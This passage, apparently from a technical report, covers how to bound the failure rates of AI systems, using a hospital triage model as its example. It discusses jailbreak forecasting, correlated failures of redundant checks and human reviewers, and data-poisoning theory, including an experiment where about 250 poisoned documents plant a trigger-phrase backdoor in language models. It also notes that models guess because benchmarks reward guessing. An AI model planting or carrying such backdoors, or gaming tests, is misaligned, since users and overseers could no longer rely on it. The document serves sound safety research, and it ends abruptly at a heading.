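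Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, and 72% of those forecasts were too low.

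A line can fit the ten highest scores well and still be wrong further out. The theory describes very large samples, and 1,000 prompts may not be enough to reach the part of the distribution where it applies. The sample can also miss an entire kind of prompt. If 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that almost always works, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The fit would then look the same as if the trick didn't exist, yet 100,000 prompts would include about ten that use it. The forecasts also assume that real users' prompts come from the same distribution as the testers' prompts, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

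### Proven lower bounds for one prompt

All the methods described so far give estimates that can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead developed a lower bound with no sampling error. They treat the possible responses to a fixed prompt as a tree, in which each branch adds one token with a known probability. If a search finds three harmful responses with probabilities of 2, 3 and 5 in a million, the failure rate is at least 10 in a million, because any further harmful responses can only add to the total.

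The tree is far too large to search completely, so the algorithm first explores likely branches where the model's internal activations resemble those for known harmful responses. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the bound will be lower but still valid, and more searching can only raise it. Once a partial response is harmful, the algorithm stops searching that branch and counts the probability of every continuation toward the bound, on the assumption that nothing added later can make the response harmless.

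The proven lower bounds are often tiny. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the highest lower bound after generating 1,000 tokens was 6 in 10 million, while ordinary sampling with the same budget gave an upper bound of about 5%. For a prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, none of the lower bounds exceeded 3 in 100 trillion. These bounds prove that the failure rate isn't zero, and the harmful responses are useful for retraining. But to show that a model exceeds a maximum allowed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on a prompt, the search would have to find harmful responses whose total probability is above that limit.

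In principle, the same tree could give an upper bound. Testers would add up the probabilities of complete harmless responses and subtract the total from 1. This works for a model that answers yes or no, but long responses can take so many forms that any search covers only a tiny share of the total probability.

### Combining proof with sampling

For some software, testers can prove that large groups of inputs never cause a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines such proofs with sampling to get both upper and lower bounds on the failure rate. Its tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions according to the program's branch conditions. It uses an automated solver to try to prove that the program behaves the same way throughout each region, and runs random tests in the regions where the solver can't.

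One example is a safety monitor that receives whole numbers, with small numbers much more common than large ones. A solver proves that the monitor never fails on numbers below 50. Larger numbers make up only 0.57% of inputs, so the failure rate can't exceed 0.57% even before testing. Further tests use only these larger numbers, which makes each test 176 times more informative than a random one.

If a fraction w of all inputs falls in the region without a proof, certifying a required failure rate r at 95% confidence takes about 3w/r tests in that region without a failure. For a required rate of 1 in a billion, that is about 3w billion tests.

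| Share of inputs without a proof | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | none |

Ray and Thakkar calculated these figures but did not test a real system to this standard. DiSE itself needs somewhat more tests, because its bounds remain valid whenever testing stops. It determined the rate exactly for 59 of 126 benchmark programs.

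The proofs require a program that a solver can analyse. The current version of DiSE handles deterministic programs that do simple arithmetic on whole numbers, and assumes that the input distribution is known exactly. A solver could prove little about a large language model, because its output depends on billions of parameters, its prompts have no known distribution, and nobody has a formula for "harmful". The general framework would still give valid bounds for such a model, but if the solver could prove nothing, the method would amount to ordinary sampling.

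The triage model is easier to test in one respect, because it can fail only on patients it flags as safe to wait. If it flags half the patients, doctors need to check only 15,000 of the 30,000 test cases to certify the required rate. The hospital still has to collect all 30,000 records, but the doctors' checking is the most expensive part of the work.

### What each method needs and provides

Testers who need an upper bound have fewer options than those who need only an estimate. The table includes ordinary sampling for comparison.

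| Method | Main assumption | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | Test cases are independent and represent real use | Ability to run the model and recognise failures | Upper and lower bounds |
| Importance sampling, including the cross-entropy method | Testers sample every important kind of failure often enough | Probability of each case or response under p and q | Estimate with an approximate interval |
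| Multilevel splitting | The score tracks progress towards failure | Internal activations, in Parulekar and Liu's version | Estimate |
| ALE | The log failure rate follows a straight line to the target | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Estimate |
| Extreme value extrapolation | The highest scores already follow the Gumbel pattern, and prompts in use resemble those tested | Elicitation probability of each prompt | Estimate |
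| Nazeri and colleagues' tree search | The grader is right, and harmful responses stay harmful as they continue | Token probabilities and internal activations | Lower bound for one prompt |
| Proof combined with sampling | The input distribution is known and the solver is sound | Source code and the ability to run it | Upper and lower bounds |

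## Can a second check bring the failure rate below what tests can show?

Suppose a weaker version of the triage model and a nurse assess the same patients, and each wrongly clears 1% of them. The hospital lets a patient wait only if both clear the patient, so the combined system fails only when both are wrong about the same patient. If their errors are independent, this happens to 1% of 1% of patients, or 1 in 10,000, which is the required rate. Testers can measure a failure rate near 1% with a few thousand cases, whereas certifying 1 in 10,000 directly takes 30,000 tests without a failure. A second check therefore seems to achieve the required rate with less testing, but only if the errors are independent.

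### What the separate failure rates can show

Write a and b for the two failure rates. Every joint failure is also a failure of each check, so the joint rate can't exceed the smaller of a and b. At least one of the two fails on a fraction a + b − (joint rate) of cases, and this fraction can't exceed 1. Hence

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint failure rate ≤ min(a, b).

If two checks each fail 1% of the time, the Fréchet bounds put the rate at which both fail together between 0 and 1%. Adding more checks with the same failure rate does not lower the upper bound.

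Majority voting can even raise the failure rate. Three models that each fail on 1% of cases make three errors per 100 cases between them. Two errors on the same case are enough to make the majority wrong, so the vote could fail on up to 1.5% of cases.

Failure rates also add up if each check covers a different danger. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three safety layers for AI agents. One checks the plan against instructions and rules, one checks that the agent is approved for its current surroundings, and one controls its movements. The agent is safe only if all three work, so if each fails 1% of the time, the agent could be unsafe up to 3% of the time.

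### Why hard cases defeat both checks

Errors can coincide even if the people who build two checks never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to one specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on case x, which measures how hard the case is. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

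joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the joint failure rate if failures are independent. The variance is zero only if all cases are equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than independence predicts.

Suppose each check misses 1% of patients overall, but misses half of the 1% who are hardest to assess. Both checks then miss the same patient in 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, of all cases, and the other patients add almost nothing. That is 25 times the 0.01% expected if the checks erred independently.

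Triage cases always vary in difficulty, because only patients who need urgent care can be wrongly cleared. If a tenth of patients need it, a check that wrongly clears 1% of all patients wrongly clears 10% of the urgent ones. Even if two such checks err independently on urgent patients, both wrongly clear the same patient in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, of all cases.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs built by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. In the formula for the joint failure rate, the covariance of the two patterns replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the 1% of patients who are hard for the model were easy for the nurse, and those hard for the nurse were easy for the model, the joint rate in the example would be about 0.76 in 10,000, slightly lower than if the two failed independently.

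Engineers often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for nuclear safety systems. It attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to common causes that disable every component at once, such as a flood, and treats the rest as independent. For two checks with failure rate p,

joint failure rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%. The common causes account for nearly all of it, so a third check would barely help. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but a new model and its checker have no such record.

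### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

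Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected if the programs failed independently. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, several programmers overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

In the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average pair failed together on about 13. Counting only the inputs on which both programs failed therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900.

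In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from several agents, in all three languages, made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

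Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the approach is useful. But one very bad program accounts for over half of the 387. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures per million, so much of the reduction came from outvoting that program. If the programs had failed independently, majority votes would have averaged less than one failure per million.

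### Language models that share mistakes

Studies have found that language models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs.

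Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models err together when they judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right on 93.3%.

If two checks have the same failure rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail on a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p) of cases. The last column of the table gives this fraction for two checks that each fail on 1% of cases.

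| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Joint failures, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 56 |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 43 |
| Two of Google's Gemini models | 0.40 | 41 |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 | 8 |
| Independent judges | 0 | 1 |

Choosing a much weaker model made a large difference here, but choosing a model from a different company made none. However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the two failure rates in a real pairing would not both be 1%. The judges also erred far more than 1% of the time, and the correlation between their errors might be different if errors were rarer.

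Evidence from code suggests that the rate of shared failures could be higher than independence would predict. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on extreme inputs 72% did. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Varying the prompt had almost no effect. Similarly, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) thought minor differences in human programmers' working environments were unlikely to prevent many shared faults.

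Developers can look for pairs of models whose responses have few patterns in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how many patterns the responses of 38 models shared. An index of shared wrong answers, on which 0 means no more than chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

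Shared errors can also make a vote less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

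### A person as the second check

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. This applies even to a nurse, who has different training from the model and can see the patient, which might otherwise make the review closer to independent.

An experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 shows how strong this influence can be. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 40 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group chose correctly 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%.

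If nurses corrected the triage model's errors at these rates, a model that wrongly cleared 1% of patients would still leave 54 to 80 failures per 10,000, compared with one if the nurse's errors were independent of the model's. The experiment can't give an exact figure for triage, because its task was different and the researchers planted the errors. The hospital can reduce the model's influence on the nurse by having the nurse record a judgement before seeing the model's output, although some patients will still be hard for both the nurse and the model to assess.

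### Measuring joint failures

The joint failure rate equals the model's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that the second check misses. Suppose the model fails on 300 of 30,000 test cases. The nurse doing the second check then needs to assess only those 300, plus enough other cases to hide which ones the model failed on. If the nurse catches all 300 failures, there are no joint failures in the 30,000 cases, and the upper bound on the joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

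This saves the nurse most of the work, but the combined system still needs as many test cases as a single model would for the same required failure rate. The second check can, however, make the system good enough to pass.

The 300 failures have to be the model's own. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a checker can catch random errors very well and still miss those that a particular model tends to make. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests dividing the checker's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a nurse missed 20% of the model's errors but only 1% of planted ones, the ratio would be 20, and a test with planted errors would underestimate the joint rate by a factor of 20.

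Testers can't avoid this testing by first proving that the two checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To check the assumption, testers would have to count how often both checks fail together, and those failures are too rare to observe.

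With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the checks fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The 95% interval for the observed rate is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), and a mistake in the answer key would make every model appear wrong on that problem. Still, no method of choosing among these models' answers could have scored above 94.8% on this set.

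### Checks that use different information

A model asked to look again at the same evidence often repeats its original error. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models answer questions about medical images and then check their answers. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. When they answered again without seeing their first attempt, they repeated or agreed with the original error 79% of the time.

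A narrower check worked better. Without being shown either answer, the model looked for one visible feature that would distinguish its original answer from an alternative. A fixed rule then decided whether the feature supported the original answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones.

For triage, the hospital could add information the model never had. No second reader of the same record can detect the new infection described earlier, but a nurse who measures the patient's breathing and temperature again an hour later might. This check can still fail on some of the same patients as the model, so testers have to measure how often both fail here too.

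### Refusing hard cases

The hospital can also have the model flag cases that look hard and send those patients straight to a doctor. In the earlier example, 1% of patients accounted for nearly all the joint failures. If the model flagged exactly those patients, and the two checks erred independently on the rest, the joint failure rate among the remaining patients would be about 0.26 in 10,000.

The benefit depends on the model recognising the hard cases, and it will not refuse a patient about whom it is confidently wrong. If it refused only 90% of the hard cases, the joint failure rate on the patients it accepted would be about 2.8 in 10,000. It would have to refuse about 97% to meet the required rate.

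Testers can bound the failure rate on accepted cases without knowing why the model refuses others. They choose the refusal rule before the test and count only the cases the system accepts, so the hospital needs 30,000 accepted cases without a failure. If testers try ten refusal rules on the same data and pick the best, the Bonferroni correction raises that number to about 53,000.

The resulting bound doesn't cover the refused patients. If the model refuses 1% of patients and doctors wrongly clear 1% of those, the doctors' errors alone add 1 failure per 10,000 patients, which is the most the hospital allows.

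## Does training on heterogeneous data put a floor under the failure rate?

A lower bound on the failure rate usually comes from counting failures. It could also come from theory, if the way developers train a model made a certain number of failures unavoidable. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure if it learns from many unvetted people who differ from each other. Other theoretical work links language models' false statements to facts that appear only once in their training data.

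### The argument from averaging

Large models need more text than anyone can vet. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and all the world's books about 10 trillion. By their estimate, a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about 1,000 trillion words in a decade. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for one of Google's large models. Some of the people and accounts that produce this data are malicious, and Facebook removed billions of fake accounts in 2019.

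Honest users also disagree. They would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, and collecting more text from each of them would not change that.

Training combines these data largely by averaging. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient from each user's data. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the model to fit those data better. The program then changes the model according to the average gradient. A malicious user can shift this average by supplying misleading data, which is called data poisoning. Defences typically discard or shrink unusual gradients, but an honest user with unusual data can produce gradients that look the same as an attacker's.

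### The theorem and its proof

Suppose N users each supply a vector of d numbers, and no vector is longer than Δ. Of these users, f are malicious. Write H for the set of N − f honest users and m for the average of their vectors. An averaging method sees all N vectors, but not who is honest, and produces an estimate e. The theorem is that no method can guarantee

(distance between e and m)² ≤ f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

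for every possible set of vectors and every possible H.

To prove it, choose any direction and call the vector of length Δ in that direction v. Let N − f users supply −v and the other f supply v. Two situations are consistent with these data:

- The f users who supplied v are malicious, so the honest average is −v.
- Those f users are an honest minority, and f of the users who supplied −v are malicious. The honest average is then −v + 2f/(N − f) × v.

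The method receives the same vectors in both situations, so it gives the same estimate. The two honest averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so the estimate must be at least half that distance, fΔ/(N − f), from one of them. Squaring this gives f²Δ²/(N − f)², which is twice the limit in the theorem.

For example, suppose nine clinics report −1, a tenth reports 1, and one of the ten is malicious. If the tenth clinic is malicious, the average of the honest clinics is −1. If one of the nine is malicious, that average is −7/9. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is −8/9, which is off by 1/9 in either case.

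The problem largely disappears if the honest clinics are known to have similar data. If their reports never differ by more than 0.01, for example, the clinic that reported 1 must be the malicious one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore call heterogeneity the bottleneck. They cite several proofs that training can resist poisoning when most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution.

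They conclude that large models are "bound to be dangerous", partly because of a similar theorem about privacy. They call for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialisation of large AI models, and of other models with many parameters trained mostly on heterogeneous user data. They object especially to rushed deployment. They also want regulators to presume that a large model breaks the law until its developer shows otherwise.

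### How large is the error?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which one user in 1,000 is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters. They assume that Δ is about the square root of the number of parameters, or 1 million, as it would be if each number in a vector were about 1 in size. They say the squared error can't be made smaller than a million.

The formula in the theorem gives half that:

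(1/999)² × (1,000,000)² / 2 ≈ 500,000.

The published figure matches the stronger version from the proof, which omits the division by 2. In both versions, squaring the error makes the problem look larger than it is. The square root of 500,000 is about 700, so the estimate may be 700 away from the honest average, while the vectors can be 1 million long. The error is then 0.07% of that length, or 0.1% with the stronger version.

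The error as a share of Δ depends only on the ratio of malicious to honest users, so it would be the same for a model with a thousand parameters as for one with a trillion. The absolute error grows with model size only because El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that Δ does.

A simple defence also comes close to the best possible result. If the training program shortens any vector longer than Δ to length Δ and then takes an ordinary average, f malicious users can move the average by at most 2fΔ/N. In the example, that is 2,000, or 0.2% of Δ.

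### A distance is not a failure rate

Even a large error in the average wouldn't guarantee a minimum failure rate, because the theorem is about distances between vectors, not what a model does with its inputs. Suppose the triage model multiplies each item in a patient's record by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and flags the patient as safe to wait if the total is below zero. Doubling every weight and the constant would move the parameters a long way without changing any decision, while changing only the constant could change the decision for many patients.

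Deriving a failure rate from the theorem would require knowing how much the error in the average changes the model's outputs on real cases, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues don't show. The honest average is also only a target for training. A model trained entirely on honest data can still fail, and an error in the average could make a model fail less often.

The theorem also describes a worst case. For any averaging method, some set of vectors leads to a large error, but real users may not supply such a set. The proof puts all the honest users at two opposite extremes. Attackers who can only supply data may also be unable to produce every possible gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that these attackers can do as much harm as attackers who can, but it covers linear and logistic regression and relies on assumptions that large neural networks don't satisfy.

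### Stronger results about poisoning

Later work better supports the concern raised in the impossibility paper. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023), three of whose authors co-wrote the impossibility paper, derives a floor for the training loss, which measures how badly a model fits the honest users' data. It criticises earlier floors for heterogeneous data as "essentially vacuous" because they assume a fixed limit on how much honest gradients differ. In one of its experiments, each of seven honest participants had a single, different data point and three other participants were malicious. A robust method still learned well, which the earlier theory could not explain.

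Allouah and colleagues instead let the differences grow with the average gradient. They assume that the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean is at most G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)². Training can then resist attack only if

f/N < 1/(2 + B²),

and even then, the worst-case excess loss is at least

G²/(8μ) × f/(N − (2 + B²)f),

where μ measures how steeply the loss curves around its minimum. If B² is 8, the method can break down once a tenth of the participants are malicious, instead of half. As the malicious share rises from 0.1% to 9%, the floor rises almost 900-fold. Training loss is closer to a failure rate than distance is, but a higher loss still need not mean more failures.

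*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) bounds the rate of wrong answers when an attacker knows which case the model will face and can replace a share η of the training examples to make the model fail on it. If a perfect rule exists, the best achievable error rate on the hardest populations is proportional to d × η, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible combination.

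Suppose ten unrelated conditions each affect 1 in 1,000 patients, and an attacker can replace 1 in 1,000 training records. The attacker could then replace roughly all the records of any one condition with misleading ones. An attacker who knows which condition a patient has can target it, so about 1% of patients are vulnerable. But the attacker has to choose a condition before training, so the finished model would fail on only that condition, or 0.1% of patients. That is ten times the triage model's required rate, though these failures occur only if someone carries out the attack.

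The floor is higher if no rule is perfect. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the excess error is then roughly proportional to √(d × η). In the example, this quantity is 10% instead of 1%. Both results omit constant factors, so they show how the error grows, not its exact size.

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives better support for the claim that larger models are more vulnerable. Hoang, who also co-wrote the impossibility paper, studied linear and logistic regression with two common defences and randomly distributed honest data. With H honest and P poisoned data points, attackers can manipulate the model arbitrarily if it has at least 169 × H²/P² parameters. With one poisoned point per 999 honest ones, the threshold is about 169 million parameters. At a trillion parameters, one poisoned point per 77,000 honest ones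 would be enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The best experimental evidence about language models comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a few documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor at every model size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack didn't work with 100 documents.

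For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the same share of users were malicious, the floor in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem would be a distance of less than two millionths of Δ. The experiment supports their warning about unvetted data, but it also shows that their formula is a poor measure of how much harm an attacker can do.

The backdoor doesn't put a floor under the failure rate either. The models behaved normally when the trigger phrase was absent, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. If the phrase never occurs in ordinary use, the backdoor adds nothing to the failure rate, but if an attacker starts using it, the operational profile changes and the rate could rise sharply.

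El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that testers can check only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and note that 15% of each day's Google searches are new. A random sample can still bound the failure rate in ordinary use, but the bound won't cover failures triggered by a phrase that only an attacker would type.

### Estimating what the training data lack

Another argument for a floor doesn't assume an attacker. It starts with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how often something new will appear.

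Suppose a clinic's first ten patients are four with flu, three with asthma, and one each with a fracture, appendicitis and a burn. Three of the ten have a condition that appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next patient has a condition not yet seen is 3/10.

To see why, we can remove one patient from the list and check whether any of the other nine has the same condition. Three of the ten patients are the only example of their condition, so the removed patient's condition is "new" 30% of the time. The estimate is rough with ten patients, but its error shrinks approximately in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients.

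If 60 of 30,000 training records for the triage model had a diagnosis that appeared only once, about 0.2% of future patients would have a diagnosis missing from the training data. That is 20 times the required failure rate, but the model need not fail on these patients. It could still classify an unfamiliar illness as urgent from a patient's low blood pressure. Missing data make errors unavoidable only if nothing in the available data helps to predict the right answer.

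### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, are arbitrary in the sense that knowing a thousand of them doesn't help anyone work out another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses such facts to derive a floor for false statements by base models, which are language models that have been trained to predict a large body of text but not yet trained further to be useful assistants.

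Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in new text concern people whose birthdays were missing from the training data. A model that predicts text well has to assign about 20% of its probability for birthday statements to statements about such people. The training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and 364 of the 365 possible birthdays for each person are wrong, so almost 20% of the birthday statements the model generates at random will be false.

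This argument requires the model to be calibrated, which roughly means that statements it generates with a given probability also occur in real text with that probability on average. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability,

rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × T/W − 7/√n,

where M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, T is the number of true facts, W is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The simplest form of the result assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors, so the floor doesn't come from mistakes in the data.

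The floor depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about what people had for lunch appear only once, about half of the model's statements about lunches will be false. There is no such floor for references to published articles, which usually appear many times, or for arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules. The last term makes the result too coarse for very low failure rates, because that term falls below 1 in 10,000 only with more than 4.9 billion documents.

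*Innovation* (2026) extends the argument. If any true statements are missing from the training data, a calibrated model must sometimes produce statements that are not in the data, and with high probability a fixed fraction of these are false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add questions to the theory and allow "I don't know" as a valid answer. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer. Let N now be the number of training examples, E the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ the miscalibration. With at least 99% probability,

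error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most 20.1%, so the floor is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. With only a million training examples, the floor would fall to 7.7%.

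### What if the model may abstain?

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system would never make a false statement if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so δ would be large and the floor would fall to zero or below.

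Abstaining removes the floor if only false answers count as failures. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about birthdays, 200 of which concern people missing from the training data. If the model guesses, it will get about 199 of the 200 wrong. If it abstains, it will make no errors on them but leave all 200 unanswered. When every question needs a correct answer, the failure rate therefore stays at about 20% unless the model can look up the missing facts.

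Models often guess because tests reward guessing. In nine of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, "I don't know" earned no credit, so guessing could only raise a model's score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so randomly guessing someone's birthday loses almost 9 points on average.

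To match the triage model's required rate, t would have to be 0.9999 and the penalty 9,999 points. The model's confidence would also have to be accurate at that level, and checking that accuracy would take about as many tests as checking the failure rate directly.

### When the input doesn't contain the answer

Heterogeneous data can also produce a floor if the same input requires different answers for different people. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model's input is "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

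Pooled hospital records could have the same problem. Suppose a code means "already seen by a doctor" at one hospital and "waiting for a doctor" at another, and that patients whose records are identical, including this code, can wait safely at the first hospital but need urgent care at the second. If each hospital supplies half of these patients and the model isn't told which hospital a record comes from, making the same decision for all of them is wrong for half. Adding the hospital's name to each record would help, but more training data without it would not.

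The triage model could still avoid failures on these patients by never labeling them safe to wait. As with birthdays, a floor on the overall error rate does not imply a floor on the rate of errors that count as failures.

### Which floors apply to a system in use?

The table separates floors on what a system outputs from floors on what a training method can guarantee against its worst case.

| Source of the floor | What can't be reduced below it | When it applies |
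|---|---|---|
| Theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues | Worst-case distance from the honest average | Unidentified malicious users, and honest users who may differ widely |
| Allouah and colleagues | Worst-case excess training loss | Malicious participants, and honest gradients that differ |
| Hanneke and colleagues | Share of cases on which an attacker could force an error | The attacker knows the case before training, and the population is the hardest possible |
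| Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues | Rate of false statements | A calibrated base model generates arbitrary facts |
| The same input needs different answers | Error rate of the system in use | The system has to answer and lacks the information that separates the cases |

Only the last floor applies directly to a deployed system, and it depends on what information the system receives. The floor for base models carries over to a deployed system only if that system remains calibrated and answers similar questions without looking anything up. The three poisoning results show that a training method alone can't guarantee safety when attackers may supply some of the data. That is a good reason to vet data and to doubt a developer who claims such a guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular model fails often.

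None of these results shows that the triage model's failure rate is above zero. To show that the model fails on more than 1 in 10,000 patients, the hospital would still have to find enough failures in testing.

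## When does a bound justify restricting a high-stakes use?

A test of the triage model on 30,000 cases can end in three ways. The table gives an example of each for the required rate of 1 in 10,000, using one-sided 95% confidence bounds.

| Failures in 30,000 tests | Lower bound, per 10,000 | Upper bound, per 10,000 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | The model meets the required rate |
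| 3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | Unsettled |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.7 | The model fails too often |

Ten failures are evidence that the model is too unreliable, but three are not. After three failures, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The hospital could restrict the model unless the test certifies it, or allow it unless the test shows that it fails too often. The next table shows how likely each policy is to lead to a restriction.

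| True failure rate, per 10,000 | Restrict unless certified | Restrict only if excess is shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 78% | under 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 3% |
| 2 | over 99% | 39% |
| 5 | over 99% | 99% |

If the hospital requires certification, it has a 78% chance of restricting a model with half the allowed failure rate. If it requires proof that the model exceeds the allowed rate, it has a 61% chance of keeping a model with twice that rate. This is the trade-off between producer's risk and consumer's risk again, and the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does.

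### What would happen without the model?

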